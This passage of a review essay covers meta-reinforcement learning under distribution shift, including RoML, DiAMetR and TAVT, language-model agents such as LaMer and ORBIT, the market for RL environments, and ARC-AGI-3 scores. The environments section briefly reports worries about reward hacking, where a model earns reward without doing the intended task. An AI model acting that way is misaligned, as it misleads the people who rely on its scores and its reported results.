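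Lin and colleagues' method requires people to supply a reward formula that varies smoothly with the task parameters and to set limits on those parameters. The dynamics must also stay the same across tasks. Lin and colleagues defend these requirements by arguing that robustness to the worst case is "challenging, if not impossible" when the family of test tasks is unknown.

### Training on the worst 5%

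Optimising for the single worst task can work poorly, since some tasks may be too hard for any agent. In *Train Hard, Fight Easy*, Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues (2023) instead maximise the average return over the worst fraction α of tasks, called the conditional value at risk. This is ordinary meta-training when α = 1, and it approaches optimising for the worst task alone as α approaches zero.

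This objective is directly connected to distribution shift because the average score over the worst 5% of tasks is the lowest average that any reweighting can produce without making some task more than 20 times as common as before. An agent that scores well on the worst 5% will therefore also score well on average under any such reweighting. This guarantee does not extend to tasks outside the support of the original distribution.

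An agent can be trained for its worst tasks by running many tasks and learning only from the worst 5%, but this wastes most of the data. In Greenberg and colleagues' experiments, it failed on every set of cheetah tasks. Their main method, RoML, trains the agent on all the tasks it runs. After each batch, it shifts the sampling distribution towards the 20% of tasks with the lowest returns. RoML can be added to any existing meta-learning method.

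The table gives the average return on the worst 5% of 1,000 test tasks for VariBAD with and without RoML, averaged over 30 training runs.

| Robot and varying quantity | VariBAD | VariBAD with RoML |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, target speed | −202 | −184 |
| Cheetah, mass | 1,072 | 1,259 |
| Humanoid, target speed | 801 | 833 |
| Humanoid, mass | 1,283 | 1,378 |
| Ant, goal position | −500 | −454 |
| Ant, mass | 1,370 | 1,385 |

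RoML raised this score in all 18 comparisons with VariBAD or PEARL, but the gain varied a lot. It was 17% for the cheetah's mass and 1% for the ant's. In one comparison with PEARL, the score rose only from 1,140 to 1,141, far less than the variation between runs.

RoML also depends on the family of distributions that a person specifies. If every distribution in the family has a single peak, RoML can concentrate on only one group of similar tasks. For example, if a cheetah found it hardest to run fast forwards and fast backwards, RoML would have to favour one of these or spread its sampling over the easier speeds in between. Because RoML selects tasks by return, it may also spend time on tasks that are hard for every agent. AdMRL and GROOVE avoid this by using regret, but they need a good estimate of what a better learner could achieve.

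### The cost in average performance

RoML improved the average return over all tasks in only five of the 18 comparisons, and only slightly. In the other 13, it did better on the worst tasks but did not raise the average. Practice on hard tasks can be a useful curriculum, but it leaves less time for common tasks and can favour more cautious behaviour.

Greenberg and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with an agent that has to reach a target on the far side of an abyss. The short route crosses a bridge that gets slippery in the rain, and the long route avoids it. VariBAD learned to take the bridge and occasionally fell. The agent with RoML took the long route, which takes longer in any weather but prevents falls in heavy rain. Its average return was still competitive in this case because falls lower the return so much.

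Ajay and colleagues use the memoryless goal search described earlier to analyze how much worse an agent does when it has prepared for a shift of the wrong size. Suppose there are 100 possible goals, and all the training goals were among four of them. At test time, some share of the goals comes from the other 96. The table gives the average number of episodes an agent needs to find the goal if its exploration is ideal for the share in the left-hand column.

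| Share of unfamiliar goals the agent prepared for | 1% are unfamiliar | 10% are unfamiliar | 50% are unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.8 | 34.5 | 148.5 |
| 10% | 12.0 | 25.0 | 82.7 |
| 50% | 24.5 | 32.8 | 69.6 |

Preparing for 50% of goals to be unfamiliar almost triples the length of the search if only 1% are, and the search more than doubles if the agent prepares for 1% when the share is 50%. If every goal were familiar, an agent prepared for 10% to be unfamiliar would need 10.5 episodes. An agent prepared for no shift would need only 4, but it would never find an unfamiliar goal.

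Ajay and colleagues therefore train several agents for different sizes of shift and choose between them at test time. Their method, DiAMetR, works like this:

1. It meta-trains an RL² agent on the original tasks.
2. It uses the recorded experience to train a model that compresses each task into a summary and predicts rewards or next states from it. In the space of summaries, the training tasks roughly follow a standard bell curve.
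3. For each size of shift, an adversary moves this distribution towards tasks on which the agent does badly, but only up to a fixed Kullback–Leibler divergence. A new agent trains on these imagined tasks.
4. At test time, Thompson sampling treats the agents as the arms of a bandit. It tries them on 250 trials, each on a task from the new distribution, and increasingly favours the agent that earns the most.

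DiAMetR was tested on an ant looking for a target, a simple robot in the wind, and robot arms that had to find or push an object. It was compared with RL², VariBAD and HyperX, a method for tasks that are hard to explore. Each of these had the same 250 trials for fine-tuning. DiAMetR did at least as well as the other methods, both when the test distribution reweighted the training tasks and when it included tasks outside the training support. Its returns fell as the shift grew, but more slowly than theirs. When the actual shift was small, the agent trained for the largest shift did worse than the agent chosen adaptively, as the goal-search calculation would suggest.

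Running 250 trials is a substantial burden. DiAMetR uses them to identify which agent suits the new distribution, so they are worthwhile only if many more tasks from that distribution follow. DiAMetR wouldn't have time to choose an agent for a robot that faces one unfamiliar task and then returns to normal work. Ajay and colleagues also assume that the new distribution stays fixed while DiAMetR is choosing.

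### Virtual tasks between and beyond the real ones

*Task-Aware Virtual Training* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) trains a single agent on both real and virtual tasks. An earlier method, LDM, created virtual tasks by mixing the summaries of real ones, but it generated only new rewards, so it couldn't represent a change in a robot's mass. The new method, TAVT, also generates next states.

First, TAVT arranges the summaries so that the distance between two tasks reflects how differently they behave. The target distance between tasks i and j is

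$$d(M_i,M_j)=\mathbb{E}_{s,a}\big[\,|r_i(s,a)-r_j(s,a)|+\eta\,W_2(P_i,P_j)\,\big]$$

The first term is the difference in reward for the same state and action. W₂ measures how far apart the two distributions of next states are, and η sets its weight. The distance between tasks doesn't depend on how the designer labelled them, but it doesn't directly measure how much the agent's behaviour has to change. For a cheetah, a target speed of 0.5 is about as far from −0.5 as from 1.5, even though moving backwards probably requires a different gait.

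TAVT then takes weighted averages of real task summaries. The weights add up to 1 but can be negative, so a virtual task can lie outside the range of the real ones. With two tasks, each weight can range from −0.5 to 1.5. If the summaries varied linearly with target speed, combining those for speeds of 0.25 and 3.25 could produce a virtual task with any target speed from −1.25 to 4.75.

To create experience for a virtual task, TAVT predicts new rewards and next states for recorded states and actions. It feeds this experience back into the encoder and penalises any difference between the resulting summary and the intended one. Another network is trained to distinguish generated experience from real recordings, which leads the generator to produce more realistic experience. The policy trains on both real and generated experience.

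Errors in the predicted next states made the agent overestimate its future reward. Kim and colleagues got the best results when they blended 10% of the predicted next state with 90% of the recorded one. The physics of virtual tasks with a different body mass therefore stays quite close to that of the real training tasks.

At test time, the agent explores for two to four episodes by following the summaries of randomly chosen virtual tasks. It switches to a new summary every 20 or 50 steps, which makes it try a wider range of behaviour. It then infers the actual task from this experience.

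The tests used six sets of simulated robot tasks. In one, a cheetah trained on speeds from 0 to 0.5 and from 3 to 3.5, and was tested at five speeds in between. In another, an ant trained on walking in only two directions, 0° and 90°, and was tested at 45°, 135° and 315°. TAVT did better than the older methods on tasks outside the training distribution. On three of the six sets, including the cheetah speeds, it performed nearly as well as a version of TAVT that had also trained on the test tasks.

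Kim and colleagues also used two Meta-World tasks, reaching for a point and pushing an object to a goal. They divided the box of possible goals into 125 cells, with the middle 27 as the inner region and the rest as the outer region. Some agents trained on the whole box. Others trained on the outer region and were tested in the inner one, or the reverse. The table gives success rates averaged over five runs.

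| Method | Reach, whole box | Reach, inner goals held out | Reach, outer goals held out | Push, whole box | Push, inner goals held out | Push, outer goals held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 97% | 56% | 48% | 94% | 78% | 55% |
| RL² | 95% | 86% | 73% | 98% | 79% | 38% |
| VariBAD | 73% | 82% | 82% | 88% | 83% | 65% |
| LDM | 76% | 87% | 79% | 83% | 77% | 72% |
| PEARL | 48% | 52% | 48% | 61% | 79% | 55% |
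| CCM | 65% | 78% | 81% | 18% | 12% | 15% |
| MIER | 61% | 62% | 65% | 59% | 45% | 61% |
| Amago | 71% | 93% | 43% | 87% | 98% | 83% |
| TAVT | 98% | 96% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 92% |

TAVT had the highest success rate on every held-out test except pushing to inner goals, where Amago, a transformer-based agent, matched it. RL² contrasted most clearly with TAVT, pushing objects successfully 98% of the time after training on the whole box but only 38% when the outer goals were new.

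The shift in these tests was physically small. Meta-World's coordinates are in metres, so the box for the reaching task measures 20 by 10 by 25 cm, and no held-out goal was more than about 3.4 cm from the training region. If the benchmark counted anything within 5 cm as a success, an arm that went to the nearest point in the training region would have succeeded every time. RL² did not need to learn a new movement for the outer goals, so it probably misjudged where the goal was or reacted badly to unfamiliar rewards. TAVT's results therefore show that virtual tasks can prevent such errors near the training range, but they provide little evidence about larger shifts.

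### What people still have to choose

The next table lists the choices that people make for each method and the test that moved furthest from the training tasks.

| Method | What people supply | Furthest test from the training tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DIAYN followed by MAML | A simulated body with the right dynamics, its observations and the number of skills | Human-written goals and speeds for the same body |
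| Meta-ADR | A range of tasks | Goal coordinates up to 2 after training up to 0.5 |
| Task selection | Candidate tasks and five samples of the target | New tasks from the target distribution |
| AdMRL | A reward formula and limits on its parameters | Velocity components up to 5 after training up to 3 |
| RoML | A task distribution and a family of alternatives | The worst 5% of the same distribution |
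| DiAMetR | Training tasks and a list of shift sizes | Targets and winds beyond the training range |
| TAVT | Training tasks and how far to extrapolate from them | Directions 45° beyond the training directions |

Meta-ADR, AdMRL and RoML need a family of tasks with known parameters. DiAMetR and TAVT don't need the parameters, because they learn their own space of tasks. But that space reflects only the differences between the training tasks. If those tasks differ only in target speed, the methods can generate a task with a higher target speed, but not one that involves a drawer, because the agent has no experience with drawers. Unlike ML10 and ML45, none of the tests in the table required the agent to transfer from one kind of object to another.

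DIAYN comes closest to removing the work of task design because nobody has to write a reward function, but it can only reward behaviour that is possible in its simulator. Training a robot to open drawers still requires someone to build a simulated drawer, and even then most of the distinguishable skills may have nothing to do with opening it.

These methods also save the least effort where the evidence for them is strongest, because a range of target speeds is easy to specify without them. People still have to build the tasks that a method picks or mixes, and building tasks was the laborious part of creating Meta-World.

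TAVT shifts some of the effort of designing tasks to tuning the algorithm. It has seven loss weights, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it trains more slowly, uses more memory and needs a relatively large number of settings. One setting controls how far virtual tasks can lie beyond the real ones. The researchers tried three values and kept the one that did best on test tasks outside the training range. With the largest value, the ant explored well beyond the area where goals could appear. A designer without access to the future tasks would have to guess this setting, much as a designer of handcrafted tasks has to guess the range.

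## Observations of language-model agents trained on many environments

Large language models start a new task with far more prior knowledge than RL² or the Adaptive Agent, because their pretraining text covers subjects such as drawers, Minesweeper and Mastermind. They can also often learn a task from examples in their context. Since 2025, several research groups have used reinforcement learning to strengthen this ability, while AI companies have trained their models on growing collections of simulated websites, offices and programming projects. All this work depends on large sets of training tasks, but only some of it is clearly meta-reinforcement learning.

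### When training counts as meta-reinforcement learning

A language-model agent that adapts to a new task only through its context is a memory-based agent. Training it counts as meta-reinforcement learning if, across many tasks, the agent earns more reward by making better use of its experience in the current task. In the clearest cases, the agent gets several attempts at each task, keeps a record of its failures and earns reward for succeeding in a later attempt. A single long attempt can also count if the agent has to discover something along the way, as in twenty questions, where it can find the secret word only by learning from the answers.

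Whether ordinary reinforcement learning on many tasks counts as meta-learning is debatable. A model that learns to program may run its code, read the error messages and fix the mistakes. The model gets a reward only for the finished program, but learning from errors helps it earn that reward, so the training could strengthen in-context learning even if nobody intended it to. A maths problem usually contains everything the model needs, so it gives less practice at learning from feedback. Large training runs probably include both kinds of task, which makes them hard to classify. Measuring whether a model improves over repeated attempts at an unfamiliar task is more informative than classifying its training.

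### Reward for a later success

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, gave a small open model, Qwen3-4B, up to three attempts at each training task. After a failure, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next attempt, which starts from the same position. Their method, LaMer, gives an action at step t of attempt n the return

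$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1}\gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)}$$

Here g is the discounted reward from one attempt, from the step shown onward, and N is the number of attempts. With γ_traj at its usual value of 0.6, a success on the next attempt counts 0.6 times as much as one on the current attempt, and a success two attempts later counts 0.36 times as much.

LaMer's objective can make a worse first attempt worthwhile. Suppose a direct approach has a 50% chance of success on every attempt, while a more exploratory one has a 40% chance on the first attempt and an 80% chance on later ones. Ordinary training on single attempts favours the direct approach. Under LaMer's objective, the exploratory approach scores about 0.72 and the direct one about 0.70.

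The table compares LaMer with GiGPO, the strongest ordinary reinforcement-learning method tested. Each number is the percentage of tasks solved within one or three attempts. Webshop is a simulated online store.

| Task | GiGPO, one attempt | GiGPO, three attempts | LaMer, one attempt | LaMer, three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 44.1 | 42.4 | 55.9 |
| Minesweeper | 52.0 | 55.1 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
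| Webshop | 73.4 | 75.2 | 67.8 | 89.1 |

LaMer did worse than GiGPO on the first attempt at Minesweeper and Webshop but overtook it on later attempts. After failing a Minesweeper board on the first attempt, LaMer solved it on the second 40% of the time, compared with 6% for GiGPO. Both methods used the same number of training attempts, though LaMer took about twice as long to train because its attempts had to run one after another.

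GiGPO had no memory of its failures in this comparison. When Jiang and colleagues gave it the same kind of memory as LaMer, its three-attempt score rose to 47.9% on Sokoban and 60.4% on Minesweeper but fell slightly on Webshop. LaMer still led by 8 to 15 percentage points, so most of its advantage came from training the model to use its memory.

Sokoban is a slightly odd test of exploration because the player can see the whole board and knows the rules. An ideal player would have nothing to discover and would solve every board on the first attempt. LaMer's improvement on Sokoban shows that the agent learned to recover from its own planning mistakes, which is useful but different from discovering how an unfamiliar task works.

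LaMer's performance also depended heavily on what its memory contained. It solved 56.4% of Sokoban boards when the memory held only reflections, but 34.8%, fewer than GiGPO, when it held only a record of past moves. The training tasks were the same, so this difference came from the design of the learning method.

### Harder boards and unfamiliar chores

Jiang and colleagues then added boxes to Sokoban and mines to Minesweeper without retraining the agents. Both LaMer and the ordinary agent got worse, but LaMer stayed ahead, by 10 points on the hardest Sokoban setting and 5 on the hardest Minesweeper setting.

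Jiang and colleagues also tested agents in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. They trained the agents on four kinds of chore, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere, and held out two others, cooling an object and moving two objects. The table gives success rates, with an unweighted average for the four training kinds.

| Agent | Training kinds | Cooling | Two objects |
|---|---|---|---|
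| Prompted model without this training | 60% | 43% | 21% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 83% | 58% | 36% |
| LaMer | 94% | 81% | 50% |

LaMer's average score fell from 94% on the training kinds of chores to 66% on the held-out kinds. The drop is probably due to harder chores rather than distribution shift, since the prompted model's score fell by about the same amount and it had not trained on any of these chores. LaMer scored 35 points higher than the prompted model on the training kinds and 34 points higher on the held-out kinds, while ordinary reinforcement learning scored 24 and 15 points higher.

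This is good evidence that meta-training can help on tasks it didn't include, although the shift was modest. Cooling an object resembles heating one with a different appliance, and moving two objects mostly means moving one object twice. On one kind of training chore, the prompted model already succeeded 92% of the time, which left little room for improvement. The experiment included no agent trained on the held-out chores, so it doesn't measure how much LaMer lost by not training on them.

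### From five games to two others

In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a method called ORBIT to train models on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack. They then tested the models on games left out of training, mazes and Mastermind (in which the player has to work out a hidden code). The agent played each task three times with the full record of earlier episodes in its context, and its reward was the number of episodes in which it succeeded. Using the same reward in every game prevents games with large scores from dominating training, a problem that also affected Meta-World.

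The comparison agent trained on the same five games but received reward for single episodes. These are the success rates in the third episode for the eight-billion-parameter version of Qwen3:

| Agent | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 22% | 27% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 45% | 21% |
| ORBIT | 55% | 59% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning improved the model substantially in mazes but made it slightly worse at Mastermind. ORBIT more than doubled the original success rate in both games. A larger version with 14 billion parameters matched GPT-5.2, a much stronger general model from OpenAI. Both training methods used the same games, so the difference between their results, like LaMer's findings, shows that the training objective matters even when the tasks are well chosen.

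Mastermind was not one of ORBIT's meta-training tasks, but it poses a familiar learning problem because Wordle also requires a player to find a hidden sequence from feedback on each guess. Qwen3's pretraining data also very likely included text about Mastermind, and the model solved some of the codes before meta-training.

Pretraining probably also explains why so few meta-training tasks were enough. ORBIT used 2,560 tasks (five games with 512 instances each), whereas the Adaptive Agent was trained from scratch on millions. A language model already has a broad prior over how games work, and meta-training can teach it to act on that prior. This reduces the work of designing meta-training tasks, but the test results then depend on a pretraining distribution that nobody has fully described.

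### Ten groups of decision tasks

*PAPRIKA*, the method in *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), fits the definition less clearly. The researchers created ten groups of text-based tasks, including twenty questions, Battleship, customer service and murder mysteries. The agent gets one episode per task, usually with up to 20 turns, and has to gather information before it can succeed. The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, attempt each task many times, then trained it to imitate successful attempts and to prefer them to worse ones.

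The model's average success rate rose by 47% of its original value after it was trained on about 22,500 recorded attempts from all ten groups. For a stricter test, Tajwar and colleagues trained the model on nine groups at a time and tested it on the one left out. On a bandit task where the agent has 20 pulls to find the best arm, the model's accuracy rose from 42.25% to 62.25% without any training on bandits. Performance also improved on the other held-out groups they report, though only minimally on Mastermind.

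Rotating the held-out group makes it less likely that one unusually easy test explains the results. However, PAPRIKA learns from a fixed set of recorded attempts, and Tajwar and colleagues lacked the computing power to compare it with reinforcement learning that collects new attempts during training. PAPRIKA's results therefore can't show whether meta-reinforcement learning transfers better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

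Tajwar and colleagues report that their environments took "a lot of human effort" to implement, even with help from a language model. They also had to filter out attempts that an environment had wrongly marked as successful, because training on them would have taught the model the wrong behaviour.

Other agents are another source of variation. *MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains language models over several episodes against a varied population of agents, so that the models learn both to explore and to exploit an opponent's behaviour. It reports better results than earlier methods on both exploration and exploitation tasks. Training against varied agents is a sensible response to the failure of the sphere-following agent, which had trained only with reliable partners.

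### Buying and building environments

AI companies now pay for environment building on a much larger scale. For *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, published by the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at startups and AI laboratories. Maths and programming tasks came first, but demand has grown for office tasks such as filing reports and editing spreadsheets. Interviewees worried most about reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing the intended task. Fixing the graders takes many rounds of revision, and maintaining quality is hard when adding more people to write tasks.

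Laboratories build some environments themselves and buy others. Jennifer Li, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, told TechCrunch that the complexity of the work pushes laboratories towards outside suppliers, according to Shafaq News. But OpenAI's Sherwin Wu has said that too few startups can keep up with the leading laboratories' needs, according to Dataconomy's *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* (2025).

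The spending figures are less certain than the trend. According to Barber and Denain, The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Wing, an investor, estimates in *RL Environments for Agentic AI* that Anthropic actually spends tens of millions of dollars a year on coding and computer-use environments, and expects total spending by laboratories to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. The host of Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat* puts one vendor's annualised revenue at $2 billion, double what it was about four months earlier, though that revenue may include sales of other kinds of training data.

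This market is consistent with the claim that meta-learning moves design work into the training tasks. A laboratory can use the same learning algorithm for spreadsheet work and software repair, but someone still has to build each simulation, write the tasks and check the grader. The interviewees' complaints resemble the problems researchers had with Meta-World's rewards and XLand's task filters.

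Spending on environments doesn't show how much they improve agents. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) attributes major recent gains to more computing power for reinforcement learning. Longer training runs need more tasks as well as more computing power, so the two tend to increase together. The market figures don't compare spending on environments with spending on algorithms, and a purchase shows only that a buyer expects an environment to be useful.

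A model may also improve at office work because it has practised office work. When a laboratory buys a simulated copy of a customer's software to train on, it brings the test task into the training distribution. This is useful, but the model can improve this way without getting better at learning new tasks. To show that the model has also become a better learner, the laboratory would need to test it on software unlike any it was trained on.

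### Rapid gains on unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 provides the strongest apparent counterexample to the claim that the training distribution tightly limits what agents can do. ARC Prize, a nonprofit, launched this collection of interactive games in March 2026. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes games in which the agent sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a set of permitted actions but is not told the rules or the goal. The score compares the number of actions the agent uses on each level with a baseline from first-time human players, and 100% means that the agent completed every level at least as efficiently as that baseline.

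On ARC Prize's semi-private games, the best verified score by a frontier model rose from 0.51% in March to 7.78% in early July. ARC Prize lists Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% later that month. GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% in September. GPT-6.2 reached 100% in November, with Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

These scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that supplies a model with observations and manages its memory. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. An adapted version also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. GPT-6.2 Astra achieved its 100% score with the adapted version (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

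ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the two versions on the earlier model:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapted harness, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The baseline came from tests with about 500 members of the public. The model evidently learned the games quickly rather than relying on long trial and error.

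The difference in scores between the harnesses could reflect a distribution shift. If GPT-6 Astra trained with its earlier reasoning available, it would have to use memory in an unfamiliar way under the standard harness. The standard harness may also discard information that any agent would need. ARC Prize's comparison can't separate these explanations, but it shows that the same weights can score very differently on the same games when the form of the agent's memory changes.

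Better memory management doesn't explain the whole improvement since July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how retaining reasoning and condensing conversations affected GPT-5.6 Sol. Tripling that model's earlier score of 13.33% on the public games would bring it to only about 40%, far below GPT-6 Astra's score. Changes to the model itself probably account for much of the remaining difference.

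Yet the older model also played much better with a more elaborate harness. Zeng and colleagues' system, Schema, has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far and use it to plan. Using GPT-5.6 Sol with its weights unchanged, Schema scored 95.35% on the public games. This was an easier test than the semi-private one, because Schema's designers could study the games and the system replayed those on which it had scored badly, keeping the better result. Even so, a procedure designed by people greatly improved the model's play without any new training tasks.

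Frieder (2026) reports in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* that an open system scored 75.56 on the ARC-AGI-3 competition's public leaderboard. The system tests possible rules with short sequences of actions and records its findings in files. It doesn't train any weights on the test games or use a learned exploration policy. According to Faisal, Tufa Labs won the competition with a score of 72.56% in the final results of 4 December.

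### Why ARC-AGI-3 does not settle the question

Keeping test games hidden prevents a model from memorising their solutions, but it doesn't guarantee that the games are out of distribution. The public games show the format, so a developer could generate thousands of similar ones for training. Each semi-private game might then be new to the model but drawn from a distribution it had trained on, much like a new XLand task for the Adaptive Agent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment only in general terms, so it's unclear whether the model practised on such games.

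Besides practice on imitations, pretraining is another possible explanation for success on the games. It covers puzzles, programming and descriptions of many video games, so the rules a model encounters may already be within the support of its prior, and the model could identify them from experience. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games have deterministic rules, fixed goals and a narrow format. Success on them is strong evidence of fast learning within that format, but weaker evidence about messy real-world tasks.

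A score of 100% also doesn't refute the 2018 claim, since the model might still learn more familiar games faster. But ARC-AGI-3 makes it hard to defend the stronger claim that an agent can learn quickly only on tasks its designers individually anticipated. Designers don't have to anticipate a particular game if broad training already covers its elements.

Developers could make the results more informative by disclosing which kinds of interactive games they used in training, how much they trained the model on them, and whether any imitated ARC-AGI-3. Comparing scores from before and after reinforcement learning, with the same harness, would help separate its effect from that of pretraining. Researchers could also run the adapted harness with a model that finished training before any of the games became public. A high score would rule out practice on imitations as the cause, though a low one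 might only mean that the older model was weaker.

It would be better still to run a controlled experiment in which researchers train two copies of a model for the same amount of time, replace all rule-discovery games in one copy's training with other tasks, and test both on the same hidden games. They could also change the meaning of an action midway through a game, add chance events, or present the same rules in a different format. To check whether a model learns from experience, they could test it again with its earlier observations removed or shuffled.

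An experiment like this doesn't require a frontier model. ORBIT's main comparison used a model with eight billion parameters and 100 training updates. Lin and colleagues suggest increasing the number and variety of games next. Removing every description of a game from the pretraining data is much harder than removing the game from meta-training, so the test games would have to be ones invented after that data was collected.
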